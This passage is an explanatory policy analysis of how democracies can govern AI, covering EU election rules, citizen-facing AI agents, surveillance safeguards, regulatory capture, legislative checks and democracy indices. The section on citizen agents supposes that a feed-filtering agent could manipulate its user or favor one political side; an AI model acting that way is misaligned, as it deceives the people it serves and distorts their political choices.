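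In November 2026 the European Commission began consulting on revised election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, with a focus on generative AI (European Commission, *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). The revision of the 2024 guidelines draws on two years of experience with the Act and the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026). The guidelines interpret a binding duty to reduce risks to elections while protecting free expression.

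That duty is vague, and a platform facing a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a platform's changes worked, because the company controls most of the data. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. Rules against these practices are harder to abuse than rules about false content, because a regulator can enforce them without deciding who is right in a political argument.

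The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, is a program of action rather than a law. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to share information about manipulation. The center's platform for civic groups, media and researchers should start work in spring 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience platform* (2026). A special committee of the European Parliament wants the Shield to have binding tools and stronger sanctions, as the Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026) reports.

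In *EU:s demokratisköld*, Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish critic of internet regulation, accepts the aim of countering covert foreign operations. He objects that the committee would also act against domestic "disinformation," give "verified sources" more visibility and cut off advertising income for content classified as false. The committee's report can't do any of this by itself, but the concern is reasonable. Investigators can expose a foreign government's hidden network with evidence about who runs it, whereas domestic disinformation often consists of disputed claims by people entitled to make them. Some critics go much further. In September 2026, Euronews' *No, the EU Democracy Shield won't overturn the French election outcome* (2026) rebutted a claim that the EU could use the Shield to rig France's next presidential election.

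### AI agents that work for citizens

Cheap language models are now widely available, so citizens could use AI to defend themselves. A personal agent might flag that five apparently independent posts share a source, check a politician's claim, or rank a person's feed by what they say they want to read instead of what keeps them scrolling. It could also help them respond to a public consultation they wouldn't otherwise have time to read.

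Some evidence suggests that parts of this would work. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had a chatbot argue with over 2,000 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) used an AI to draft statements that groups of British participants could agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

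In 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and invited about 450 of the people who volunteered to discuss fraudulent online advertisements in small groups by video. AI summarized the conversations. The participants' proposals contributed to a law that required platforms to do more to verify advertisers. *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026) proposes that Council of Europe countries develop large AI-powered consultations on difficult issues.

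An agent that decides which posts look suspicious could itself manipulate its user, because it influences everything they read and the company behind it could favor one side. The eight-week experiment with a subtly biased chatbot suggests that this would have little effect on any one issue, but filtering a whole feed is a stronger intervention than adding an occasional argument. People would be safer if they could switch providers easily, see why the agent had flagged a post, and rely on independent tests of how it treats rival parties.

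A deeper objection is that delegation can replace participation. An agent may accurately represent the preferences of someone who has never taken part in a consultation, but that person still isn't taking part. People often change their minds when they have to explain their views to others who disagree, and agents that only bargain over fixed preferences would skip this step. A losing side also needs to see how a decision was made in order to accept it, and hardly anyone could follow a settlement among millions of language models the way they can follow a show of hands.

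Defenders of these agents can reply that democracies already depend on delegation. Citizens leave most decisions to representatives and rely on parties, unions and lawyers to speak for them. Someone with two jobs and no time for meetings may have to choose between an agent and no voice. This is a good argument for agents that translate documents, explain proposals or draft a comment for the user to correct. It is a much weaker argument for letting an agent vote or decide what its user thinks, because the user can't easily notice the agent's mistakes, while voters can at least remove a representative who makes bad decisions.

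Public consultations could also become useless if many people let AI agents comment for them. If an agent can write a thoughtful comment in seconds, an official may receive a million without knowing how many people cared enough to read the proposal. Attending a meeting or writing a letter takes effort, so politicians can judge from it how strongly people feel. Randomly selected groups like Taiwan's avoid much of this problem, because the organizers know who the participants are and require them to turn up.

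## How can courts, legislatures and regulators keep surveillance and industry influence in check?

The most promising checks apply in advance, such as a warrant before a search or a rule that stops companies from choosing their own auditors. Courts can rule afterwards that surveillance was illegal, but by then officials may have used the data for months. Hardly anyone has tested these checks on AI, so much of the evidence comes from medicines, tobacco, finance and pollution control.

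### Warrants and purchased data

A warrant requires officials to persuade a judge before they search. As AI makes data easier to analyze, the time needed to get a warrant becomes a more important limit on surveillance. If each warrant took three hours of police and court time, separate warrants for a million people would take 3 million hours, however fast a model could analyze the results.

One warrant can also cover many people. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a "geofence" warrant to get Google's data on phones within 150 meters of the building during the hour around the crime. They narrowed the anonymous list in stages and obtained the identities of three users, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that obtaining his location history was a search under the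 Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The decision doesn't ban police from getting such records, as Macdonald (2026) notes in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*.

The case concerned data that police had demanded from a company. Agencies can still argue that they need no warrant for similar data they buy from a broker. In April 2024 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Montana adopted its own rule on such purchases in 2025.

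### Combined databases

The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts agencies from disclosing personal records without consent and requires them to give public notice when they change how they use those records. Its biggest recent test involved SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system for checking immigration status. In 2025 the department linked SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload entire voter rolls. An AI agent could do far more with the combined records than with separate ones, although this kind of matching doesn't require AI.

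If SAVE can't confirm that someone is a citizen, the state has to ask that person for proof of citizenship. By September 2026 the system had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 of them, about 1 in 2,300, as potential noncitizens, according to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Some of the people flagged were eligible voters, since SAVE can't confirm the citizenship of certain groups of foreign-born Americans. The groups challenging the system said the government hadn't released the system's error rate.

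In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded SAVE system for violating the Privacy Act and two other laws. The D.C. Circuit refused to revive it in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), partly because the government had raised its central arguments only after losing. On September 25 the Supreme Court allowed the system to resume while the case continues.

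In *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Supreme Court's majority relied on a 1996 immigration law under which no official may restrict agencies from sharing citizenship information with DHS, regardless of any other law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that this wording restrains officials and agencies but doesn't cancel restrictions that Congress itself wrote into other laws. The majority called that distinction "illusory" because officials would have to invoke those laws to refuse a request. Jackson also objected that the majority had ignored the risk of states canceling the registrations of new citizens.

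Whether the courts failed here depends on who read the 1996 law correctly, but the Privacy Act was a weak safeguard either way. The expanded system ran for about 13 months before a judge stopped it, and the 1996 law's sharing clause will probably override the act's limits. To make such limits last, a legislature could list the permitted uses of each database and state that general sharing clauses in other laws don't add to them. States do need some way to check that voters are citizens, but they could make individual inquiries and publish error rates.

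Legal victories can also come late. In early 2025 the Office of Personnel Management gave DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, access to millions of federal employees' records. Judge Denise Cote ruled in October 2026 that this had violated the Privacy Act. The court will decide on a remedy later (Trujillo, *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, 2026), and the government argues that no further relief is necessary (The Dispute Index, *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules*, 2026). Even if a court orders officials to delete their copies of the records, it can't undo decisions they have already made using that data.

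Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, calls for a broader Privacy Act and independent oversight. An independent body could examine a plan to combine databases before it takes effect, which a court usually can't do. But its members need protection from the government they oversee. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it with too few members to open new investigations.

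### Audit logs and the right to challenge a decision

An audit log records who searched for what, and when. The FBI keeps one for its searches of a database of messages that US intelligence agencies collect from foreigners abroad. The database also includes messages from Americans. Reviewers of the log found improper searches for protesters and for donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then required agents to opt in to searching this database, write down a reason, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to under 60,000 in 2023, although one cyberattack investigation accounted for more than half of the 2021 total.

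AI agents could run more searches than any inspector could read. Inspectors would need their own copy of the search log that the agency couldn't edit, and software to pick out suspicious patterns. They would also need the power to investigate, because without it they couldn't use the log to uncover misuse.

People also need a way to contest the government's conclusions about them, but individual appeals may not fix a faulty system. Under its Robodebt scheme, Australia's government compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with averages calculated from tax records, accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, and left them to prove otherwise. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled that such debts had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal, so no higher court set a precedent, and the scheme continued until 2019. A right to challenge works better if a successful appeal obliges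 the agency to review everyone in the same position.

### Remedies for capture

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise outside industry, funding AI research independently, and adopting stronger transparency and ethics rules. The table lists specific measures of this kind and the channel of influence each could block.

| Remedy | Channel | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts in government | Information capture | Officials can test a company's claims themselves |
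| Public funding and computing power for research | Academic dependence | Researchers can study questions companies would rather avoid |
| Lobbying disclosure | Private lobbying | Opponents can see what a company asked for and reply |
| Cooling-off periods | Revolving door | Former officials' contacts lose value before they can use them |
| Auditor independence | Pressure on auditors | A strict auditor doesn't lose the client |

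Evidence from drug regulation suggests that experts help most when companies have to give them all their results. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. By the agency's analysis, 51 percent of the trials had positive results, but the journals made it appear that 94 percent did. The agency knew about the failed trials because companies had to submit them too. An AI regulator would need a similar right to see unpublished safety tests. This would be harder to enforce, because AI developers run many informal tests, whereas drug trials follow a plan set in advance.

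Research on tobacco shows why it matters who pays for science. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94 percent concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. However, companies may have chosen researchers who already agreed with them.

Company funding probably affects AI research in a way closer to how it affects medical research, where companies also sell useful products. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined earlier studies and found that company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices was 34 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions than other research. AI researchers also depend on companies for access to models, so public grants will do little good if developers can cut off anyone who publishes unwelcome results.

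Lobbying registers usually record that a meeting took place, but not what the company wanted. Much of what historians know about tobacco lobbying comes from internal documents that lawsuits forced companies to release. AI lobbying records would be more useful if they included the changes to a law that each company requested.

One argument for cooling-off periods is that clients seem to pay lobbyists for their contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when the senator left office, even though their expertise hadn't changed. The prospect of an industry job doesn't always make officials lenient, though. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that, on the whole, lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined private law firms had been tougher in their cases, perhaps to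 demonstrate their skill. A government that needs AI experts should therefore probably restrict them from lobbying former colleagues rather than from working in the industry at all.

### One regulator or competing private overseers?

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that governments license several private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to take part and met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and would give companies a single target to influence. He adds that if it made a mistake, nobody else would be trying a different approach.

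The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient overseer, as happened with credit ratings. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings and rated bonds lower than Moody's, which charged issuers. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that competition made the problem worse. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older two gave higher ratings that predicted default less well.

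Company auditors face similar pressure. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that private auditors can be honest if the companies they audit don't control them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors and normally chose and paid their own. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had another team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that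 a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The same three changes could apply to AI auditors, although an AI safety audit is much harder to recheck than a measurement of chimney smoke.

Paying private regulators to catch unsafe companies can also weaken oversight. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which these regulators decide whether to invest in good methods, and AI companies see that decision before choosing how safely to behave. Suppose good oversight costs $1 million more per company, and the government pays a regulator a $2 million bounty for each unsafe company it catches. If good oversight makes every company behave safely, the regulator spends the extra $1 million per company and earns no bounties, so it does better by cutting quality.

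Bova and colleagues recommend paying overseers unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. In one example, a careful overseer earns $2 million and keeps $1 million after costs, while a careless one that misses a violation keeps the full $2 million unless the government finds out. Carelessness is more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 50 percent, so the government needs considerable expertise of its own.

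In the model, a market of this kind balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does. But the model assumes that the government can force companies to use an overseer, whereas Ball's system is voluntary. A developer could leave if the standards became too strict, although it would lose its legal protection.

Central regulators can also become dependent on the companies they oversee. Before two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees. The best arrangement for AI may be several private auditors whom a public body assigns, pays and checks. This keeps some of the variety Ball wants while preventing companies from choosing lenient auditors. The public body could still be captured, but outsiders could compare its decisions with the auditors' reports.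 Waiting for failures to expose bad auditors would be dangerous, since serious AI accidents may be rare until one causes great harm.

### Giving legislatures time to object

A legislature can't keep surveillance or industry influence in check if the government rushes laws through before members have time to read them. In 2013, Hungary's parliament changed its freedom of information law in less than 48 hours. Members had 180 minutes to propose amendments, which a committee rejected in under five minutes (Rogers, *Parliamentary Rules in Democratic Backsliding and Resilient Design*).

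Rogers, writing for International IDEA, recommends banning fast-track procedures, or making them harder to use, for laws that affect fundamental rights or democratic institutions. The ban has to cover every shortcut, as Poland's experience shows. Its constitution forbids urgent treatment of bills on elections and the structure of public authorities, but when the Law and Justice party came to power in 2015, it made heavy use of bills from individual members, which face fewer requirements. Their share of bills rose from about 15 percent or less in the two previous terms to more than 40 percent in the party's first full year in power.

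Legislatures can also pass urgent bills faster without skipping any steps. In Colombia, an urgent bill goes ahead of other business, and committees from both houses can discuss it together, but it still passes through every stage. In Singapore, by contrast, parliament can pass an urgent bill before a council has checked whether it discriminates against minorities.

Opposition rights are most useful when they make information public, because a majority can't undo a disclosure the way it can reverse a vote. Spain's Official Secrets Committee, which receives classified information, has one member from each parliamentary group. A similar committee could oversee secret AI surveillance. In Spain, however, each member needs the support of three-fifths of parliament, so large parties can block someone they distrust. In Denmark, two-fifths of members of parliament can delay most bills for 12 days,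 which gives experts time to study a surveillance bill without letting the opposition block an elected government's program.

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to separate the people who make a decision from those who benefit from it. In Slovenia, a council with representatives of all the parties decides whether a bill is urgent, so the government can't decide alone. The same principle would keep a legislator with shares in an AI company from leading an inquiry into that company. But even good rules give little protection against a party with enough votes to rewrite them, as Orbán's had. Strong opposition rights can also lead to obstruction. In Colombia, opponents of President Álvaro Uribe sometimes created procedural errors so that they could later challenge laws in court.

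A sunset clause makes a power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* describes how the United States and Canada put expiry dates on some of their new counterterrorism powers after the September 11 attacks. The US Congress made most of the expiring powers permanent in 2006. Canada's parliament, in which the government lacked a majority, let two investigative powers lapse in 2007 but restored them six years later.

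WFD, a British organization that supports democracy abroad, found that sunset clauses often fail to end emergency laws and that proper reviews are central to making them work (WFD, 2022). Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act was due to expire after two years, with a parliamentary review every six months, according to PeaceRep's *COVID-19, Emergency Legislation, and Sunset Clauses*. At the first review, the House of Commons debated for 90 minutes and could only keep or end the temporary powers as a whole. Before renewing an AI surveillance power, legislators should at least see how often officials used it, how many errors they made, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. They should also be able to end one part of the power without ending the rest.

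### Speed and delegated powers

Ordinary legislation may still be too slow for AI. Ball notes that many legal thresholds for advanced models failed to cover the first reasoning models, even though these were among the most capable in the world. Legislatures can deal with this by setting the aim in law and letting officials update the details.

The danger is that officials will use a delegated power for something other than its intended purpose. After the 2016 coup attempt, Turkey's government used its emergency powers to shut down a weekly vigil for people who had disappeared in police custody decades earlier. A power can also grow without an emergency, as in the SAVE case, because an old permission to share information allows more once computers can search everybody's records together.

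The EU's AI Act delegates power in a more limited way. The European Commission can change the amount of computing power above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months or revoke the Commission's authority to make changes. That authority renews automatically every five years unless one of them objects. In Canada, a standing committee with members from government and opposition parties reviews regulations made under delegated powers.

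It seems reasonable to let governments introduce rules on AI developers faster than new state surveillance. A company wrongly ordered to do an extra safety test can usually appeal and recover from the delay, but if an agency wrongly builds a database of every citizen, recovering all the copies may be impossible. Officials should therefore need a new law before they use AI to search records for a new purpose, but could update technical safety standards under existing powers.

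Governments can also abuse powers that let them act quickly against companies. The Pentagon used existing supply-chain laws to blacklist Anthropic within days of their dispute, and the courts still disagree about whether this was retaliation. A regulator with such powers should have to publish its reasons and evidence, and a court should be able to suspend its orders before the company suffers lasting damage.

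## Which signs distinguish adaptation from erosion?

The clearest signs are in a rule's details and the record of its use, such as whether it also binds the government and whether a court can overturn it in time to matter. National democracy scores can show that a country is in trouble, but they come too late and are too broad to show what AI contributed.

### How the Liberal Democracy Index works

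Much of the research on erosion relies on the Liberal Democracy Index, a score from 0 to 1 that the V-Dem Institute publishes for 179 countries. The score combines an electoral index with a liberal component.

The electoral index measures whether voters elect the officials who govern, how clean the elections are, freedom of association, the share of adults who may vote, and freedom of expression. V-Dem calculates a weighted average of these five components and also their product, then takes the midpoint of the two. Averaging lets a strong component make up for a weak one, while multiplying lets any weak component pull down the score.

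The liberal component has three parts, according to WeSIS's *Liberal democracy index*. They are equality before the law and individual liberty, the limits that courts place on the executive, and the limits that the legislature places on it. If E is the electoral index and L is the liberal component, the formula in V-Dem's codebook is:

LDI = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Raising E to the power of 1.585 lowers middling scores. An electoral score of 0.5 becomes 0.33, so a country with that score can't get more than 0.5 overall, even if its courts and legislature are perfect.

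For 2024, for example, V-Dem gave the United States 0.84 on the electoral index and 0.75 on the Liberal Democracy Index, which implies a liberal component of about 0.89. Raising 0.84 to the power of 1.585 gives 0.76. The three terms of the formula are then 0.19, 0.22 and 0.34, which add up to 0.75. For 2025, the electoral index was 0.74 and the Liberal Democracy Index was 0.57, so the liberal component must have fallen to about 0.74.

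The electoral index and the liberal component contributed about equally to the fall in the overall score. If only the electoral index had fallen, the overall score would have been about 0.65, and if only the liberal component had fallen, it would have been about 0.66. But the electoral index fell mainly because its ratings for free expression and the media dropped. V-Dem's experts rate elections only in years when a country holds them, so the 2025 score still reflects how officials ran the 2024 vote.

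Typically five or more experts rate each indicator that requires judgment. A statistical model combines their ratings into a range of plausible scores, allowing for disagreement. For the United States in 2025 the range was 0.51 to 0.62, and even 0.62 is well below the 2024 score. Only 36 of more than 25,000 annual scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year drop.

### The 2026 edition

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries as becoming more autocratic and 18 as becoming more democratic at the end of 2025. The US score fell by 24 percent in one year, the largest fall in the country's history, and the report no longer classes the US as a liberal democracy. It describes US elections as largely unaffected "for now."

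These data end on December 31, 2025, so they don't cover the 2026 midterms. In March, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, called the midterms a critical test and said the score would fall further if the election indicators also declined, according to the science news service idw. The Democrats' gains in November suggest that voters could still punish the president's party. But V-Dem hasn't yet published its experts' ratings of how fairly officials ran the vote.

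The same data on democracy can look alarming or fairly reassuring. Nord and colleagues write that the average person now has about as much democracy as in 1978, while V-Dem's steering committee points out that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. Both statements are correct because some of the countries that declined, such as India and the United States, have very large populations. If every country counts equally, the average is back at its 1995 level.

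V-Dem recalculates every past score in each edition, and its *Download the data* page warns that comparing scores from different versions can mislead. The previous edition put the average person at 1985 levels, but the gap between that and the 1978 figure doesn't show that the world lost seven years of progress in one year.

### What predicts resilience

Independent courts are one of the best predictors that a democracy will survive. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) identifies 96 episodes in 64 countries between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy's electoral index fell by at least 0.10 in total. Of the 84 episodes that had ended, only 19 left the country still a democracy.

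Where judges were independent and the executive obeyed their rulings, erosion was less likely to begin, and democracy was more likely to survive if it did. Strong legislatures showed no clear link with either outcome, perhaps because the leader's own party often controls them. Long experience of democracy helped at both stages. Wealth may have helped prevent erosion, but it made no detectable difference once erosion was under way.

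Boese and colleagues don't claim that courts caused these outcomes. A leader too weak to take over the courts may also be too weak to end democracy, in which case independent courts would be a sign of that weakness. The researchers used each country's court ratings from the year before, which reduces this problem. It doesn't remove it, because an attack on the courts can take several years.

*Democratic Resilience in the Twenty-First Century* (Croissant and Lott, 2025) studied 103 democracies since 2000 and found that those with more "resilience capacity", a broad set of strengths, were better at preventing erosion and avoiding breakdown. Capacity did not predict whether a country recovered afterwards.

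In the working-paper version of their study, which covered 94 democracies, Croissant and Lott scored capacity from 0 to 1 by combining nine measures of institutions, political parties, civil society and citizens' trust. A democracy with a score of 0.2, like Madagascar in 2005, had a predicted 5 percent chance of starting to erode in a given year, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 22 percent. With a score of 0.6, like Finland in the 2010s, the predicted chance was 0.2 percent.

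Five of the nine measures come from V-Dem, whose data also determine which countries count as eroding. Some of the link could therefore reflect experts giving the same country consistently good or bad ratings. The result for recovery is weaker still, because it is based on only 33 recoveries and erosion may have damaged a country's capacity before the researchers measured it.

### Do recoveries last?

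Countries often recover from democratic erosion, at least over the long run. A V-Dem policy brief based on research by Marina Nord and colleagues reports that 46 percent of the episodes of erosion that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown that the country then reversed. The brief calls these U-turns the most common form of democratic resilience.

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, object that this count is a poor measure of whether democracy lasted. They found that 36 of 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended with the country undemocratic. Among countries that had returned to democracy, about 82 percent before 1994 kept their new level of democracy for at least five years. Since then only two of about 20 have, Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

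The five-year test is strict, because a country can fail it without becoming an autocracy again. But it is consistent with Boese and colleagues' finding that democracies that have eroded before are more likely to erode again. Caution also makes sense because conditions can change quickly. One version of V-Dem's brief named the United States as a recent example of a democracy that had stopped eroding without breaking down, but the US score then fell more in 2025 than any other country's.

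In *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, Levitsky and Way (2023) make a more optimistic argument, based on survival instead of recovery. Most countries that became democracies between 1975 and 2000 have stayed democratic even after the favorable international conditions of those years ended. They credit economic development, urbanization, and the difficulty of keeping an authoritarian government in power. This is compatible with short-lived recoveries, because would-be autocrats may also fail to make their gains last.

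Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons why recoveries fade. Officials and judges appointed by the old government obstruct reform, the new leaders want to stay in power, and the world has become less favorable to democracy. Zambia illustrates the second. Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed on false charges, won the presidency in 2021 after campaigning for democracy and the rule of law. His government later introduced the 2025 cyber laws, which expand monitoring and interception. Nord and colleagues now rate Zambia as a borderline autocracy. They still list it as a U-turn because they don't count a new breakdown until the country holds an election as an autocracy.

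A new government would be especially tempted to keep an AI surveillance system built by its predecessor. The system keeps working after its builders lose office, and the new government may have good reasons to leave it running, such as fighting terrorism or crime. If the system had an expiry date, the new government would have to defend it in public to keep it.

### Can experts measure democracy?

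Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that some of the apparent worldwide decline in democracy may come from changes in how experts score countries. If gloomy news coverage has made experts stricter, scores could fall even where nothing has changed. Little and Meng looked instead at facts that require less judgment, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade.

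V-Dem researchers led by Carl Henrik Knutsen replied that they found little sign of experts becoming harsher over time. The project also found no systematic link between experts' personal characteristics and their ratings. Croissant and Lott add that supposedly objective facts often need interpretation too, and that relying on them alone leaves out much of what makes a country democratic. For example, counting election defeats does not distinguish Orbán's victories in Hungary from those of a popular leader who won on equal terms.

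The criticism seems more serious for slow global trends than for sudden changes in one country. A gradual shift in experts' standards could produce a small worldwide decline, but it can't easily explain why the drop in the US score in 2025 was about three times the next largest. Experts on the United States might all have reacted to the same alarming news, so it helps to check their ratings against events that anyone can verify. For instance, experts rated Congress as investigating the executive less, and a count of hearings and subpoenas could confirm or contradict that.

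### Why the scores can't isolate AI

Even an accurate democracy score would reveal little about AI, partly because it arrives late. V-Dem publishes its ratings for a year in the following March, and ratings of elections may not change for several years. Boese and colleagues counted a decline as an episode of erosion only once the electoral index had fallen by 0.10. A police force could install a surveillance system, use it throughout an election campaign and make it routine before any score changed.

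The scores also combine too many things. Suppose a country's ratings for clean elections and freedom of association are 0.90, its liberal component is 0.89, all its adults can vote, and all its leaders are elected. If AI monitoring makes people so cautious that the country's rating for freedom of expression falls from 0.90 to 0.85, its Liberal Democracy Index falls by less than 0.03. V-Dem's plausible range for the United States in 2025 was 0.11 wide, so a change this small could easily be noise.

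A larger fall would still have many possible causes. In 2025 the US government used AI to help choose people to deport, but it also came into conflict with courts, universities and the press. The index doesn't measure AI's effect separately. Comparing countries doesn't isolate that effect either, because AI spread almost everywhere at about the same time. Beraja and colleagues learned more about facial recognition by comparing prefectures within China, which a single national score doesn't allow.

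### Signs to look for

Observers can learn more, and sooner, from particular rules and contracts. The table below is a synthesis of findings from different researchers, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It asks five questions:

- **Who gains?** Bianchi and colleagues found that even reformers tend to keep powers that help them stay in office. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also depends on whose interests a policy serves.
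- **Does the rule bind the government?** Nord and colleagues found that public administration became more impartial in 12 of the 18 democratizing countries and less so in 21 of the 44 autocratizing ones.
- **Can a court reverse it?** This comes from Boese and colleagues' results on judicial constraints.
- **Does the power expire?** Bianchi and colleagues describe how repressive laws outlast the governments that passed them, and WFD found that expiry dates work only with proper reviews.
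- **Can outsiders inspect it?** Nord and colleagues found more media censorship in 32 of the 44 autocratizing countries, and legislatures investigating the government less in 20.

| Channel | Question | Sign of adaptation | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Who gains? | Any candidate can have a suspected fake checked | Officials decide which criticism of them is false |
| | Binds the government? | Official videos need the same labels as everyone else's | Only attacks on officials are illegal |
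| | Courts? | A judge can restore a post before the vote | Appeals finish after the vote |
| | Expires? | Emergency powers end with the election | The government can extend them alone |
| | Inspection? | Every order is public, with reasons | Orders are secret |
| Surveillance | Who gains? | Searches follow evidence of a crime | Searches concentrate on protesters and journalists |
| | Binds the government? | Officials who misuse the data face punishment | Security chiefs can exempt their own searches |
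| | Courts? | A judge approves a search in advance | People never learn that a search took place |
| | Expires? | Lawmakers see error rates before renewing the power | Temporary access becomes permanent |
| | Inspection? | Inspectors hold their own copy of the search log | The agency can edit the log |
| Policy influence | Who gains? | An exemption covers every firm that poses little risk | An exemption fits one donor or supplier |
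| | Binds the government? | Ministers must disclose meetings and shareholdings | Ministers can waive the rules for themselves |
| | Courts? | Competitors and the public can challenge a contract | Only the favored company can sue |
| | Expires? | Contracts end on a set date and rivals can bid | The state can't operate without its supplier |
| | Inspection? | The changes each company asked for are public | The public sees only that a meeting took place |

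The signs depend on each other, so adding up the good ones and subtracting the bad ones would be a mistake. A right of appeal offers little protection if the government chooses the judges, and an expiry date does little if parliament always renews the power without debate. For a similar reason, V-Dem partly multiplies its components rather than only adding them.

Some signs of erosion have innocent explanations. A police force may keep an ongoing search secret to avoid warning a suspect, and an exemption may fit one company because only one company makes the product. Several signs together are much stronger evidence of erosion than one, though even one is a reason to ask questions.

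Researchers could test the table on the misinformation laws that Bradshaw and colleagues counted. One team could answer the five questions from the original text of each law, without knowing how the law was later used. Another could record whether the authorities used it against journalists or opposition politicians. The questions would add little if the answers predicted abuse no better than a country's existing democracy score.

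### One emergency rule, two drafts

Suppose a country expects many deepfakes before an election, and its parliament receives two drafts of an emergency rule. The drafts share a title and an opening paragraph about protecting voters from deception.

Under the first draft, anyone can ask a technical panel whether a recording is fake. Each party in parliament names one member of the panel. The panel must answer within 24 hours and publish its reasons. Platforms must label a fake, but they must remove it only if it gives false instructions about how to vote. The rule also applies to the government's own videos. A person whose post the panel labels can appeal to a court, which must decide within 48 hours. The rule lapses when election officials certify the result, and only a new vote in parliament can revive it.

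Under the second draft, the interior minister can declare an information emergency. The ministry can then order platforms to remove, within an hour, any "manipulated or misleading" content that undermines trust in public institutions. Official accounts are exempt. Appeals go to the ministry. Courts can hear them only after the emergency ends, and the minister decides when it ends. The orders are secret, supposedly to stop hostile states from learning how the ministry detects fakes.

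Suppose that, a week before the vote, somebody posts a genuine recording of the finance minister asking for a bribe, and the minister claims that AI made it. Under the first draft, the panel publicly reports that it found no evidence of fabrication. The recording stays up, and the denial becomes harder to believe. If the panel mistakenly labels the recording as fake, a court can correct the error before the vote. Under the second draft, the recording disappears within an hour and the person who posted it can go to court only after the election, so the law gives the minister a liar's dividend, the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake.

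The second draft's one real advantage is speed. If a fake video on the eve of the election shows a candidate withdrawing, the panel's answer 24 hours later could come too late. The ministry could act within an hour, though it may act more slowly if the candidate belongs to the opposition. Parliament could speed up the process in the first draft without giving the ministry this power, for example by letting the election authority immediately attach a warning that expires after 24 hours unless the panel confirms it.

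The first draft could still fail in a country where the ruling party controls the courts. It could also become more like the second through small amendments. Parliament might let the panel's chair decide urgent cases alone, then let the government appoint the chair, then apply the rule all year because politicians are always campaigning. Each change would have a plausible justification, as Orbán's changes to Hungary's courts did.

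The panel's published decisions would provide an early warning. Suppose the governing party and the opposition each submit 100 recordings, and the panel labels 45 of the government's and 5 of the opposition's as fake. The panel might be biased, or more fakes might really have targeted the government. Independent experts could find out by checking a random sample of the 200 recordings without knowing who submitted them. They couldn't do this under the second draft, because nobody outside the ministry would know which recordings it had removed.

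## What makes the governance of AI safety legitimate?

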